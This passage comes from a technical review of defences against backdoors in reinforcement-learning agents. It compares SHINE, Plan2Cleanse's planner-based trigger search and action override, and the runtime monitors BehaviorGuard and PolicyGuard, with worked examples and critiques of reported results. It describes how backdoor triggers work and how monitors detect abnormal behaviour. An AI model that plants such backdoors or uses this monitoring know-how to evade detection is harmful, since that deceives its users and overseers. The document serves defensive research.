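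Other teams in 2026 rate SHINE more favourably. Yu and colleagues credit SHINE, BIRD and PolicyCleanse with "high defensive capabilities", but criticise all three for relying on abnormal rewards and costly retraining. Guo and Huang ran SHINE using its official code and the code for EDGE. They gave SHINE whole episodes and used it to predict which steps were triggered. Good predictions would support SHINE's trigger search, but they wouldn't confirm the scores after repair that Chen, Chin and colleagues failed to reach.

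SHINE isn't the only method whose results depend on who runs it. Three teams tested the projection defence of Bharti and colleagues in Breakout.

| Tested by | No defence, untriggered | No defence, triggered | Projection, triggered | Projection as share of untriggered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Guo and colleagues | 298 | 8.0 | 140 | 47% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 22.3 | 16.4 | 2.5 | 11% |
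| Chen, Chin and colleagues | 22.9 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 94% |

The first team's scores are on a different scale, possibly because game lengths differed. The other two teams' undefended agents scored nearly the same, yet the projection almost completely restored one team's agent and left the other's far worse than no defence. Yuan and colleagues used the official code and reported the best of several settings, so an obvious lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. Results this far apart make it risky to rank defences by how they perform as baselines in a competitor's paper.

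## Plan2Cleanse: searching for triggers with a planner and overriding the policy's actions

PolicyCleanse trains a new network for every random seed, and until that network finds moves that work, it learns little about which moves were nearly right. In Plan2Cleanse, published in May 2026, Chen and colleagues replace the network with a planner, a program that tries series of opponent moves in a simulator and concentrates on the ones that have hurt the suspect most. They also use a planner to repair the suspect. When an opponent's move resembles part of a known trigger, the planner simulates alternatives to the suspect's next action and plays the best one. Neither the search nor the repair requires the suspect's weights.

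### Tree search when the moves are continuous

The planner is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the starting position, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. The program repeatedly follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new move there, simulates the game for a while and uses the result to update the value of every move on the path. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe the search as a balance between exploring new moves and exploiting moves that have done well. In the trigger search, the tree branches only on the opponent's moves, because the suspect's actions come from its frozen policy.

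Plan2Cleanse scores each sequence of opponent actions by the negative of the suspect agent's discounted return, so a sequence scores higher when the suspect earns less. The search goes 60 steps deep for ant agents and 10 for humanoid agents.

A Go program can list the legal moves, but a humanoid's 17 joint commands are continuous, so the number of possible branches is infinite. *Continuous Monte Carlo Graph Search* (2022) points out that this makes standard tree search infeasible. Chen and colleagues adapt a solution from *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020). At each node, the moves tried so far divide the space of possible moves into Voronoi cells. Each cell contains everything closer to one tried move than to any other. With probability $\omega$, the planner picks its next move at random from the whole space.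 Otherwise, it picks at random from the cell of the best move so far.

Earlier methods also divided the space into cells, but they had to choose which dimension to cut along, which is difficult when there are many dimensions. Kim and colleagues sample from the best cell without constructing any cells, by drawing random points until one is closer to the best move than to any other. They tested this part of the method on functions of up to 20 variables, a range that includes the humanoid's 17. They also designed it for objectives that jump suddenly, such as the number of objects a robot has packed. Following a gradient may not work on such objectives, and a humanoid's fall is the same kind of jump.

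### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the opponent's move is a single number between −1 and 1, such as the command to one arm joint, and the suspect collapses only if the number is between 0.55 and 0.65. Outside that range, the suspect does slightly worse as the number gets closer to the range. A search might go as follows, with invented scores.

| Try | Drawn from | Move | Score | Best cell afterwards |
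|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole range | −0.5 | −25 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | Whole range | 0.3 | −18 | −0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | Best cell | 0.7 | −9 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | Whole range | −0.9 | −26 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 5 | Best cell | 0.6 | 60 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

The edges of the best cell lie halfway between the best move and its neighbours. After the second try, the boundary between the moves −0.5 and 0.3 is at −0.1. A move drawn from the whole range has a 5% chance of landing in the band that makes the suspect collapse, but by the fifth try, a move drawn from the best cell has a 20% chance.

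The improvement depends on how scores slope outside the band. If every harmless move scored the same, the choice of best cell would be arbitrary, and the search would be no better than guessing until it hit the band. A misleading slope would be worse, because most tries would go to the wrong region and only the occasional draws from the whole range could correct this.

### Passing scores back up the tree

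A trigger usually takes several moves, so the planner has to credit an early move for what it makes possible later. It sets the value of a move to its immediate score $r_t^{(-)}$, which is the suspect's reward at that step with the sign reversed, plus the discounted value of the best move found after it:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t^{(-)}+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

Suppose an opening move has an immediate score of −5, and the planner has tried two moves after it, with scores of 60 and −25. Using the maximum of the two, the opening move is worth $-5+0.995\times60\approx54.7$. Averaging them would give only 12.4. The maximum makes more sense because a trigger needs only one continuation to work, however many others fail.

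The maximum is reliable only if the same moves always lead to the same result. Kim and colleagues assume a deterministic environment for this reason, and *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) notes that their tree method covers only deterministic problems. If results vary by chance, the maximum is just the luckiest result. For example, if a harmless move's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 trials will be about 2.5. A suspect that samples its actions would cause this problem even in a deterministic simulator.

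Kim and colleagues also prove that their search approaches the best plan as its budget grows. The proof requires the planner to evaluate each new move repeatedly before adding another, because a move's value changes as the search below it continues. Plan2Cleanse's detection algorithm doesn't do this, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily apply to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with several random seeds.

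### From a high score to an accepted trigger

The planner replays its highest-scoring sequences to check that they make the suspect fail, which should remove many that scored well by chance. A humanoid counts as failing if its centre of mass drops suddenly. For ants, the test is the same outlier rule as in PolicyCleanse, but with a different baseline. PolicyCleanse measured the ant's normal rewards against an idle opponent, while Plan2Cleanse uses 500 random action sequences. The new baseline should still work if the opponent's stillness is the trigger, but the old one would not.

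Chen and colleagues also compare the accepted sequences with the planted trigger. For each kind of agent, they measure the distance from one true trigger to 100 found triggers and to 100 samples of a clean agent's movements. The found triggers are closer on every measure. The simplest measure adds up the differences between joint commands. For ants, its average is 4.5 for found triggers and 5.6 for clean movements. For humanoids, the averages are 8.9 and 12.7.

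The comparison doesn't include random sequences, which might be just as close to the planted trigger. The published distances look like averages per step. If so, and if joint commands run from −1 to 1, a random command differs from an idle joint by 0.5 on average, and from a joint at its limit by 1. If a trigger held one joint at its limit and left the rest idle, similar to the bent limbs in some of Chen and colleagues' triggers, random commands would be at an average distance of $7\times0.5+1=4.5$ from it for an ant and $16\times0.5+1=9.0$ for a humanoid. These are almost exactly the distances of the found sequences. The sequences found for humanoids can't be purely random, since random search rarely works on humanoids, but these distances don't show that they resemble the planted trigger.

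### Detection in Run to Goal

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Run to Goal with ants and humanoids, using ten backdoored agents for each. They ran each method on 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the TDSR, the share of seeds that yielded a trigger, with its standard deviation.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.946 ± 0.032 | 0.997 ± 0.010 |
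| PolicyCleanse | 0.595 ± 0.175 | 0.609 ± 0.083 |
| Random search | 0.586 ± 0.235 | 0.030 ± 0.021 |

The humanoid results are the best evidence for the planner. Random moves almost never make a humanoid fall, so the scores must be guiding the planner usefully. For ants, random search does as well as PolicyCleanse, which raises doubts about what an ant "trigger" is. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ant's more limited range of motion makes finding a trigger by chance more likely. Guo and colleagues did not try random search on their backdoored agents.

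The full procedure found no triggers in clean models. Chen and colleagues also ran a test with random noise added to the rewards, and they report no false positives in 100,000 episodes and almost no change in the TDSR. They don't report how many separately trained clean agents they tested, which matters because some clean agents may be much easier to beat than others.

PolicyCleanse did worse here than in its original paper, where a single seed was enough to detect about 80% of agents in three of the four games. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference for humanoids to the training budget, and say the original figure corresponds to 3,000 episodes. The two budgets are hard to compare because Guo and colleagues count training iterations, which took them eight or nine seconds each. That is long for one game of 60 to 90 steps, so an iteration may have covered several games. If so, the detector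 got much less training from 1,000 episodes than it would have from 1,000 iterations. The re-test shows that the planner needs fewer games, but not that PolicyCleanse would still do worse after full training.

The difference also shrinks when the aim is to judge a whole agent. If seeds are independent and every agent is equally difficult, running PolicyCleanse on four seeds gives a defender a better than 95% chance of detecting a backdoored agent in either game. Plan2Cleanse needs one seed for humanoids and two for ants to reach the same threshold. For these backdoors, its main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer seeds.

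### How quickly the planner finds a trigger

In humanoid games, Plan2Cleanse took an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger, while PolicyCleanse took 765, about 17 times as many. In ant games, the averages were 384 and 1,296, so PolicyCleanse took only about three times as many.

These averages probably don't describe the search for the first trigger. With a depth of 10 steps, 46 steps are fewer than five full sequences, and the planner starts with random moves. If 1,000 random sequences yield a trigger on only 3% of seeds, one sequence works about 0.003% of the time, assuming all seeds are equally difficult. Scores from so few sequences seem unlikely to guide the search to a trigger that fast. The averages make more sense if they are the total steps in a run divided by the number of triggers found, because a planner that has found one trigger can quickly find others near it. A defender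 who needs only one trigger will probably need more than 46 steps to find it.

The search also worked when Chen and colleagues removed every reward except +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. Over 30 seeds, the TDSR stayed close to 1. This is surprising for humanoids, because the planner simulates only 10 steps ahead, while most of Wang and colleagues' triggered games took 60 to 70 steps to end. Most simulations should have stopped before they reached a reward, so the planner would have had no way to compare moves. The fall test may have provided one, since the method allows a defender to use such tests as rewards, but the appendix doesn't explain the result.

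### Backdoors that seldom activate

The planner's advantage is largest in a simulated mobile network, where the suspect policy assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. The attacker controls one phone and triggers the backdoor with a series of crafted signal measurements. A series counts as a trigger if another phone with a previously stable signal loses its connection.

Chen and colleagues built three groups of controllers. The trigger activates the backdoor nearly always in the first group, moderately often in the second, and rarely in the third.

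| Method | Nearly always | Moderately often | Rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.735 |
| PolicyCleanse | 0.949 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
| Random search | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

PolicyCleanse does as well as Plan2Cleanse when the backdoor activates reliably. If it activates rarely, a defender would need 24 seeds with PolicyCleanse for a 95% chance of catching a controller, compared with three for Plan2Cleanse, again assuming that all controllers are equally difficult, which they probably aren't. PolicyCleanse's TDSR for this group has a standard deviation of 0.133, larger than its mean. If this is the spread across controllers, the search may almost never work on some of them, and adding seeds would help little.

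Distance from the base station also affects the results. With phones far from it, where the normal data rate is low, Plan2Cleanse reached a TDSR of 0.72 and PolicyCleanse 0.40. With phones nearby, the task was harder for both methods, and they performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues explain that a strong normal signal masks the trigger's effect. The same could happen in a game if the suspect agent is so much stronger than its opponent that it can lose some reward without risking defeat, although nobody has tested this.

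### Overriding the suspect's actions

Detection leaves the defender with a tree of positions and dangerous regions around the opponent moves that led to failure. The method also marks several positions before each failure as dangerous, so that the repair can begin early. During a real game, the repair works as follows:

1. The defender checks whether the opponent's move falls in a dangerous region. If it doesn't, the suspect acts as usual.
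2. If it does, the planner copies the current state into the simulator and runs 500 short simulations from there.
3. The first simulation follows the suspect's own policy. The others add random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to its actions for the first few steps and then follow the policy unchanged.
4. The planner adds up the suspect's discounted rewards in each simulation and plays the first action of the best one.

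The suspect's weights stay the same, and the suspect regains control once the opponent's moves leave the dangerous regions. Its original action is always among the candidates, so the replacement does at least as well in the simulation. The replacement can still do worse in the real game, for example if the simulator is wrong or the action causes trouble after the simulation ends.

The simulations are very short. Chen and colleagues found little benefit from looking more than four steps ahead, although a triggered humanoid may take dozens of steps to lose. The planner must therefore judge actions by the small rewards the suspect gets at each step. If rewards came only at the end of the game, simulating four steps would usually reveal no difference between the candidate actions. The experiment with such rewards tested detection but not repair.

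The noise also keeps the planner close to the suspect's own choice. Suppose a triggered humanoid sends its knee a command of −0.3 when 0.2 would keep it upright. The correction is five standard deviations away, so 500 simulations would almost never include it. The repair therefore has to begin while the suspect's actions are still nearly right. Chen and colleagues aim for this. They argue that a triggered agent drifts away from good play over several steps and that early corrections stop errors from adding up.

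However, early corrections don't prevent the suspect from observing the trigger. The opponent can complete its gesture whatever the planner does, and a recurrent network may retain it. Once the opponent returns to normal movement, the suspect regains control. It could then begin to fail, and no dangerous move would reactivate the planner. The humanoid results below suggest that this problem doesn't make the defense fail. The dangerous regions may be wide enough to keep the planner active long after the trigger, but the paper doesn't report how many actions the planner overrode.

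Wide regions would also cause unnecessary overrides. In the one-dimensional example, the best cell runs from 0.45 to 0.65, so half of it consists of harmless moves that an ordinary opponent would sometimes make. Chen and colleagues say that normal play is unaffected, and in Atari the defence did not change scores when there was no trigger. But the Atari version looks for a patch of pixels in a particular part of the screen, which is less likely to appear by chance in ordinary play than an arm movement that resembles the trigger. For the two-player games, they report win rates only with the trigger present.

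### Win rates and what the planner adds

In humanoid games with the trigger, PolicyCleanse's retraining raised the backdoored agent's win rate from 34.7% to 39.7%, and Plan2Cleanse raised it to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0% of games against the same opponent. By the usual calculation, which divides the gain in win rate by the original gap to the clean agent, PolicyCleanse restored 41% of the loss and Plan2Cleanse restored 151%.

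A figure above 100% can't measure removal of the backdoor alone. Chen and colleagues say that replanning also stabilises the control of a complex body, which would help any agent. A much older experiment with backgammon programs, none of which had a backdoor, supports this. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) simulated each possible action, with the original program making all later decisions, and played the action with the best average result. They report that this reduced the error rates of a range of programs, including a very strong one, in some cases by a factor of five or more.

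A defended agent could thus win more games while its backdoor still does damage. Suppose the planner would raise a clean humanoid's win rate from 47% to 60% in the same games. The defended agent's 53.3% would then be 6.7 points below what the planner can achieve without a backdoor, even though it is higher than the clean agent's 47%. The comparison with PolicyCleanse has the same problem, because its retrained agent plays without a simulator. To separate the planner's general benefit from its effect on the backdoor, somebody would have to give the clean agent the same planner and let it override actions at the same points.

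With ants, the order was reversed. PolicyCleanse reached 40.3% and Plan2Cleanse 31.3%, although the planner had found triggers on far more seeds, so a higher TDSR doesn't guarantee a better repair. Chen and colleagues think the ant's triggered behaviour is more subtle and spread over more steps, which makes it harder to correct locally. Alternatively, many of the accepted ant sequences may have little to do with the planted trigger. Their dangerous regions would then be in the wrong places, and the planner wouldn't override the policy's actions when the real trigger came.

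In the radio network, Plan2Cleanse kept the average data rate above 11.5 GB/s for controllers whose backdoors respond moderately often or rarely, close to the 12.1 GB/s of a clean controller. PolicyCleanse recovered less, and the gap grew as the backdoor became less responsive. This result is easier to interpret than a win rate above the clean level, but planning could be adding skill here too.

### What the repair requires

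Detection requires fairly little, because a defender with a deterministic simulator can return to any position by restarting the game from the same seed and repeating the moves. Repair has to start from the middle of a live game, so the defender needs to copy the motion of both agents' bodies and the suspect's memory into the simulator. If the suspect's interface doesn't expose its memory, the defender might have to replay the whole game to the suspect before each simulation. At step 100, a four-step simulation would then take more than 100 queries, and 500 simulations would take more than 50,000.

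The defender also has to recognise the opponent's move. The stored regions consist of joint commands, which a simulator can record directly, but a player in these games sees only the opponent's position and joint angles. Against a physical opponent, the defender would have to infer the commands after seeing the resulting motion. The one-step delay may not matter for a 25-step trigger, but errors in the inferred commands could cause missed triggers or false matches.

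Overriding one action in the MuJoCo games takes about 2,000 simulated steps (500 simulations of four steps each), or 2,500 with the five-step horizon listed in the appendix. At 2,000 steps per action, overriding the agent throughout one 25-step trigger takes 50,000 simulated steps. Chen and colleagues used the same number of state–action pairs for PolicyCleanse's entire retraining. That retraining happens once, while the planner has to run again whenever an opponent makes a dangerous move. The planner also has to finish before the agent's next action, and the Plan2Cleanse paper gives no timings for the MuJoCo games.

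The radio network needs much less computation, about 50 simulated steps per override. On a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti graphics card, each override took 26.1 milliseconds on average. Chen and colleagues consider this well within the control loop's budget of 10 milliseconds to one second, but it is too slow for a loop with a 10-millisecond budget.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the planner can tolerate a moderately inaccurate simulator when simulations are short, since errors have little time to build up and it only has to rank the candidates correctly. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. In the appendix, they add noise to the rewards and make them sparse, but they don't change the physics. A useful test would be to plan with the wrong body mass or ground friction and measure how many of the recovered wins disappear. Even a small error in a four-step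 prediction could change the ranking if the best candidates differ by very little.

Overriding also does not protect against a trigger the search has missed, because the planner never starts. Retraining has a better chance, since changing the weights to correct one response may weaken a similar one, but nobody has compared the two repairs on triggers left out of the search. The search could also miss a backdoor that does harm without lowering the reward, a weakness Yu and colleagues criticise in earlier defences. Chen and colleagues answer that the defender can define other failures to search for, such as a fall or a lost connection, but the defender must then know in advance what kind of harm to look for.

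## BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard: watching for abnormal actions during play

Plan2Cleanse can't respond to a trigger that its search has missed. Two other defences skip the search and monitor the suspect agent as it plays. BehaviorGuard (Yu et al., IJCAI 2026) measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from their usual values, and replaces some actions if the shift persists. PolicyGuard (Guo and Huang, ICML 2026) flags individual time steps that look unfamiliar and leaves the response to the user. Both defences leave the agent's weights unchanged and need recordings of normal play to define what is usual.

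### The drift score

The defender first runs the policy in clean games and records the probability of each of its $K$ actions at every step. For action $k$, these probabilities have a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$. If the policy gives the action a probability of $p_{t,k}$ at step $t$ of a later game, the behavioural drift score for that step is

$$\text{BDS}_t=\tfrac12\left(z_{t,1}^2+\dots+z_{t,K}^2\right),\qquad z_{t,k}=(p_{t,k}-\mu_k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon),$$

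where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a policy has three actions, with invented means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. At some step, it gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first probability is two standard deviations too low, the second is normal, and the third is four standard deviations too high, so the score is

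$$\tfrac12\left((-2)^2+0^2+4^2\right)=10.$$

In the clean games, each squared term averages about 1, so the average score for a three-action policy is about 1.5.

The means are taken over all of clean play, regardless of the situation, so a rare but correct action can score very high. If a clean agent takes some action with probability 1 on 1% of steps and probability 0 on the rest, that action alone adds about 50 points whenever it appears. The score can't distinguish an emergency manoeuvre from a malicious action, so the defence has to rely on how long the unusual behaviour lasts.

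### Judging a game and correcting an action

Yu and colleagues judge a whole game by combining its average drift score with a tail statistic. They first estimate the density at each score, meaning how common that score is, by placing a small bell curve on every score and adding the curves. The tail statistic is the share of steps whose density is below the 5th percentile of the densities in clean games. They standardise both numbers against clean games, add them, divide by $\sqrt2$, and flag the game if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean games.

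About one clean game in 20 will raise an alarm by design. If games were independent, a defender who flagged a policy after a single alarm would wrongly flag a clean policy 64% of the time over 20 games. The share of games that raise an alarm is a better guide to whether a policy has a backdoor.

The correction happens during the game. The defender compares each step's drift score with a threshold, the 95th percentile of scores for single clean steps. If five steps in a row score above this threshold (the window $L=5$), a guard switches on and replaces each action with probability $p=0.5$ until a step scores below the threshold. If clean steps exceeded the threshold independently, five in a row would occur in about one in 60,000 games of 60 steps. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so false alarms will be more common than that.

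The replacement is the action that the agent most often took at the same step number in clean games, whatever position the agent is in now. This could plausibly work in an Atari game that always opens in much the same way, but a humanoid at step 40 could be on either foot, and a command meant for the other foot might trip it. The two-player results are still good, which is hard to explain. Giving a clean humanoid the same replacements at random moments would show how much harm they do.

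In Atari, Yu and colleagues found that replacement probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 clearly helped and that higher ones added little. Corrections came too early with short windows and too late with long ones. They report no such tests for the two-player games, where the best settings could differ.

### Wider scores in Atari, narrower ones in Sumo

Backdoors had opposite effects on the spread of drift scores in the two kinds of game. In Breakout, a clean agent's scores were tightly concentrated, and the backdoored agents' scores were more spread out, with heavier tails. In Sumo, the clean agent's scores were widely spread because its opponent kept changing the situation, and the backdoored agents' scores fell in an unusually narrow range. Yu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the fixed strategy that BackdooRL forces on the victim. They may be right, but the clean agent was a feed-forward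 network and the backdoored agents were LSTMs, and that difference alone might explain the narrower range.

The narrowing is a problem for the tail statistic. Their algorithm, as written, computes the density at each step from the scores of the game being judged. If those scores lie close together, the densities are high and few steps fall below the threshold. The tail statistic then drops, and because the detector flags only high totals, the game looks more normal.

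For multi-agent games, their supplement adds a third measure, the density change rate, which is the average absolute change in density from one step to the next. They argue that a trigger abruptly changes the distribution of scores, and that this measure detects the change. It may also help simply because halving the spread of the scores roughly doubles the height of the density curve, which makes the differences between steps larger. The density change rate would then rise when the scores narrow, while the tail statistic falls.

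The supplement compares the detector with and without this measure, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered games for each task. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random triggered game scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Game and body | AUC: without → with density change | Triggered win rate: without → with density change |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid | 0.84 → 0.98 | 34.0% → 50.2% |
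| Sumo, humanoid | 0.80 → 0.96 | 26.0% → 37.0% |
| Run to Goal, ant | 0.82 → 0.97 | 36.0% → 50.8% |

Using the density change rate, the detector catches 88% to 92% of triggered games and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The guard restores only 52% to 59% of the lost wins if it doesn't use this rate.

These figures measure how well the detector recognises a game in which the trigger has appeared. Yu and colleagues also say that a backdoor leaves traces before anyone triggers it, which would let a user reject the policy in advance. The experiment doesn't test this claim, since every backdoor counted as detected had been triggered.

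### Action probabilities in continuous games

The drift score needs a list of actions with a probability for each. Atari games have such a list, but the commands that move the ants' and humanoids' joints are continuous numbers. Yu and colleagues describe the competitive games as continuous, but in their supplement they still use the formula for discrete actions and have the policy choose its most probable action from a list. In their conclusion, they leave continuous-action policies to future work.

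The paper doesn't explain how the two-player agents got their action probabilities. One way would be to divide each joint's range into bins. With three bins per joint, a 17-joint humanoid would have 51 probabilities if the defender treated the joints separately, or about 129 million if each combination of bins counted as an action. Alternatively, the defender could apply the score to the average command and spread that many continuous policies compute for each joint. But BackdooRL trains its agents to copy recorded actions, and a network trained that way may output only the action. These choices affect how sensitive the score is and what access the defender needs, so nobody could reproduce the two-player results from the paper alone. The team's published code may settle the question.

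### Win rates in two-player games

The table gives the win rates Yu and colleagues report when the opponent performs the trigger, averaged over 1,000 games. The first row shows the same undefended agents without the trigger.

| Defence | You Shall Not Pass, humanoid | Sumo, humanoid | Run to Goal, ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no trigger | 48.7% | 33.0% | 49.9% |
| None | 18.3% | 15.9% | 18.8% |
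| Direct retraining | 27.7% | 27.8% | 37.4% |
| BIRD | 43.6% | 29.3% | 42.4% |
| SHINE | 47.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | 47.8% | 36.6% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard restores 97% of the lost wins in You Shall Not Pass, 121% in Sumo and 99% in Run to Goal. When the trigger is absent, the defended agents win 51.0%, 33.3% and 49.4% of their games, so the guard does little harm to ordinary play. BehaviorGuard leads SHINE by less than one percentage point in the two humanoid games, which is well within the reported spread. The comparison does not include PolicyCleanse.

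The figures for the other defences need more caution, because earlier papers' results predict almost all of them. In You Shall Not Pass, direct retraining restored 31.0% of the lost wins in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. Restoring the same share for the new agent gives

$$18.3+0.310\times(48.7-18.3)\approx27.7,$$

which is exactly the figure in the table. The same calculation with the published BIRD and SHINE results reproduces eight of the nine figures for direct retraining, BIRD and SHINE to the first decimal place. For games without the trigger, adding the published change in win rate to the new agent's original rate reproduces all nine.

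Separately trained agents would be unlikely to match this closely, since the reported spreads in the triggered games range from 1.2 to 6.6 points. The most likely explanation is that Yu and colleagues scaled the published results to their own agents, but they don't mention scaling, and they say they implemented direct retraining themselves. Until somebody explains the match, the table shouldn't count as an independent test of BIRD, SHINE or direct retraining. The match doesn't cast the same doubt on BehaviorGuard's own figures, because there are no earlier results to compare them with.

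SHINE's result with ants is the one exception. The calculation gives 50.2%, slightly above BehaviorGuard's 49.7%, but the table lists 45.2%. The 45.2% figure is Yu and colleagues' main evidence for their conclusion that SHINE struggles with the sequential triggers in competitive games.

### Time costs

BehaviorGuard takes much less time to set up than defences that retrain the policy. Yu and colleagues timed four methods on single-agent games with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, running 1,000 games after setup.

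| Method | Setup | Running 1,000 games | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 13.75 minutes | 13.75 minutes |
| BehaviorGuard | 18.8 minutes | 16.2 minutes | 35 minutes |
| BIRD | 1.3 hours | 13.8 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| Projection by Bharti and colleagues | 0.9 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| SHINE | 6.75 hours | 13.6 minutes | 6.75 hours |

The totals for BIRD and SHINE leave out the time spent running the games, so BehaviorGuard's advantage is slightly larger than the totals indicate. But BehaviorGuard monitors the policy for as long as it is in use, which adds about 18% to the running time. It saves time over BIRD for roughly the first 25,000 games, after which the extra running time would outweigh its shorter setup. There are no timings for the two-player games.

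### One backdoored member of a team

The same monitoring can protect a cooperative team, whose members share a reward and depend on each other's actions. Chen, Zheng and Gong's MARNet attack (2022) plants backdoors in such teams, using particular textures in the agents' observations as the trigger. Yu and colleagues cite it as evidence that poisoning one member can make the whole team fail. Yuan and colleagues, however, describe MARNet as having several victims, and they retrain every agent.

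Later attacks show more clearly that one backdoored agent can compromise a team. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) put a backdoor in only one agent of a team that fights small battles in the video game StarCraft II. They report a 91.6% attack success rate and a change of only 3.7% in the team's clean performance. *BLAST* (2025) also attacks a whole team through one backdoored agent. A user who tests most of the agents separately could therefore still end up with a compromised team.

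BehaviorGuard's test used MARNet to attack teams trained with two standard algorithms, QMIX and COMA. QMIX learns a value for each member's actions and combines them into a team value, while COMA trains the members' policies with a shared value network. The trigger cut the win rate from 99.1% to 21.9% for QMIX and from 95.1% to 35.7% for COMA. With BehaviorGuard, the teams won 96.9% and 94.2% of their games. SHINE did slightly better with QMIX, at 98.6%, and worse with COMA, at 88.1%. Some of the comparison figures again match earlier work. For example, direct retraining reaches 82.6% with QMIX in both papers, although the undefended teams had different win rates.

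Teams can also contain backdoors that react to behaviour, and a series of movements is harder to describe than a texture. *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026) studies attacks in which one agent's actions change what a victim observes, in settings where agents can't always see each other. Yu and colleagues tested a team attack triggered by sequences of agents' actions, similar to the one in *BLAST*. BehaviorGuard restored about 95% of the lost performance, compared with 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD.

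In a cooperative game, the guard covers the whole team. The defender counts how many of each member's last five steps were abnormal, combines the counts into one number, and switches the guard on if that number reaches five. The guard then replaces each member's action half the time, even if that member has no backdoor.

The paper doesn't say how to combine the members' counts, but the choice matters. No member's count can exceed five, so an average would reach five only if every member were behaving abnormally. One backdoored agent in a team of five would bring the average to just one. Taking the largest count would catch that agent, but a false alarm from any member would then disturb the whole team. This problem doesn't arise in competitive games because the defender guards only the victim.

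### PolicyGuard's measure of unfamiliarity

PolicyGuard needs less access to the policy than BehaviorGuard, because it uses the agent's observations and chosen actions but not its action probabilities. The defender also needs a clean environment that returns rewards. Guo and Huang use one to collect 20,000 games of up to 200 steps each.

The defender trains a Gaussian process on these games. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a variance, which indicates how uncertain the prediction is. The model comes from EDGE, which SHINE uses to find the steps that decided a lost game. A recurrent network turns each step and its history into a point, and the Gaussian process learns to predict the game's final reward from these points. PolicyGuard uses only the variance, not the predicted reward, to raise an alarm.

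Comparing a new step with every recorded one would take too long, so the model summarises clean play with 600 learned reference points. Let $\mathbf{k}_t$ be the list of similarities between step $t$ and the reference points, $K$ the table of similarities among the reference points, and $\Sigma$ the uncertainty that remains at them after training. If a step's similarity to itself is 1, its variance is

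$$U_t=1-\mathbf{k}_t^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t+\mathbf{k}_t^\top K^{-1}\Sigma K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t.$$

With a single reference point and the last term left out, the variance reduces to 1 minus the square of the similarity. The similarity falls off as $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance in units of the model's length scale. A step at a distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.88 and a variance of 0.22. At a distance of 2, the similarity is 0.14 and the variance is 0.98. A step unlike anything in clean play therefore gets a score near 1.

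The model was trained on complete games, but a defender needs to intervene before the game ends. Guo and Huang therefore create artificial complete games by joining the moves so far to the remaining steps of recorded clean games. They compute the variance of the current step in each one and average the middle half of the results, so that a few poorly matched endings don't distort the score. Performance was best with more than 64 artificial games.

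The PolicyGuard paper also gives a proof that triggered steps get higher scores on average. The proof assumes that these steps lie farther from the reference points than ordinary steps do, which is most of what must be true for the defence to work. Its next claim, that greater distance from every reference point always means higher variance, is false in general. For example, if two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and the last term is again left out, a step with a similarity of 0.6 to both has a variance of 0.62, while a step with similarities of 0.59 and 0.40 is farther from both but has a variance of only 0.56. The evidence that PolicyGuard works therefore comes from the experiments.

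### Step-level results

Guo and Huang tested all four BackdooRL games. They also tested a hard-coded backdoor, in which an explicit condition in the program switches from a clean policy to a separate failing one. A black-box user can't see this condition. The table gives the AUC for telling triggered steps from ordinary ones, first for the trained backdoor and then for the hard-coded one.

| Method | Run to Goal, ant | Run to Goal, humanoid | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
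|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | 0.617 / 0.502 | 0.759 / 0.502 | 0.786 / 0.506 | 0.708 / 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.781 / 0.803 | 0.789 / 0.796 | 0.802 / 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.826 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.766 / 0.827 | 0.895 / 0.904 | 0.896 / 0.901 | 0.881 / 0.881 |

PolicyGuard does best in every case except against the trained backdoor in the ants game, where SHINE is slightly ahead. Across the trained backdoors, PolicyGuard averages 0.859, compared with 0.796 for SHINE. Its low ants result is hard to reconcile with a separate test in the same game, where Guo and Huang report values above 0.85 for trigger lengths from 5 to 20 steps.

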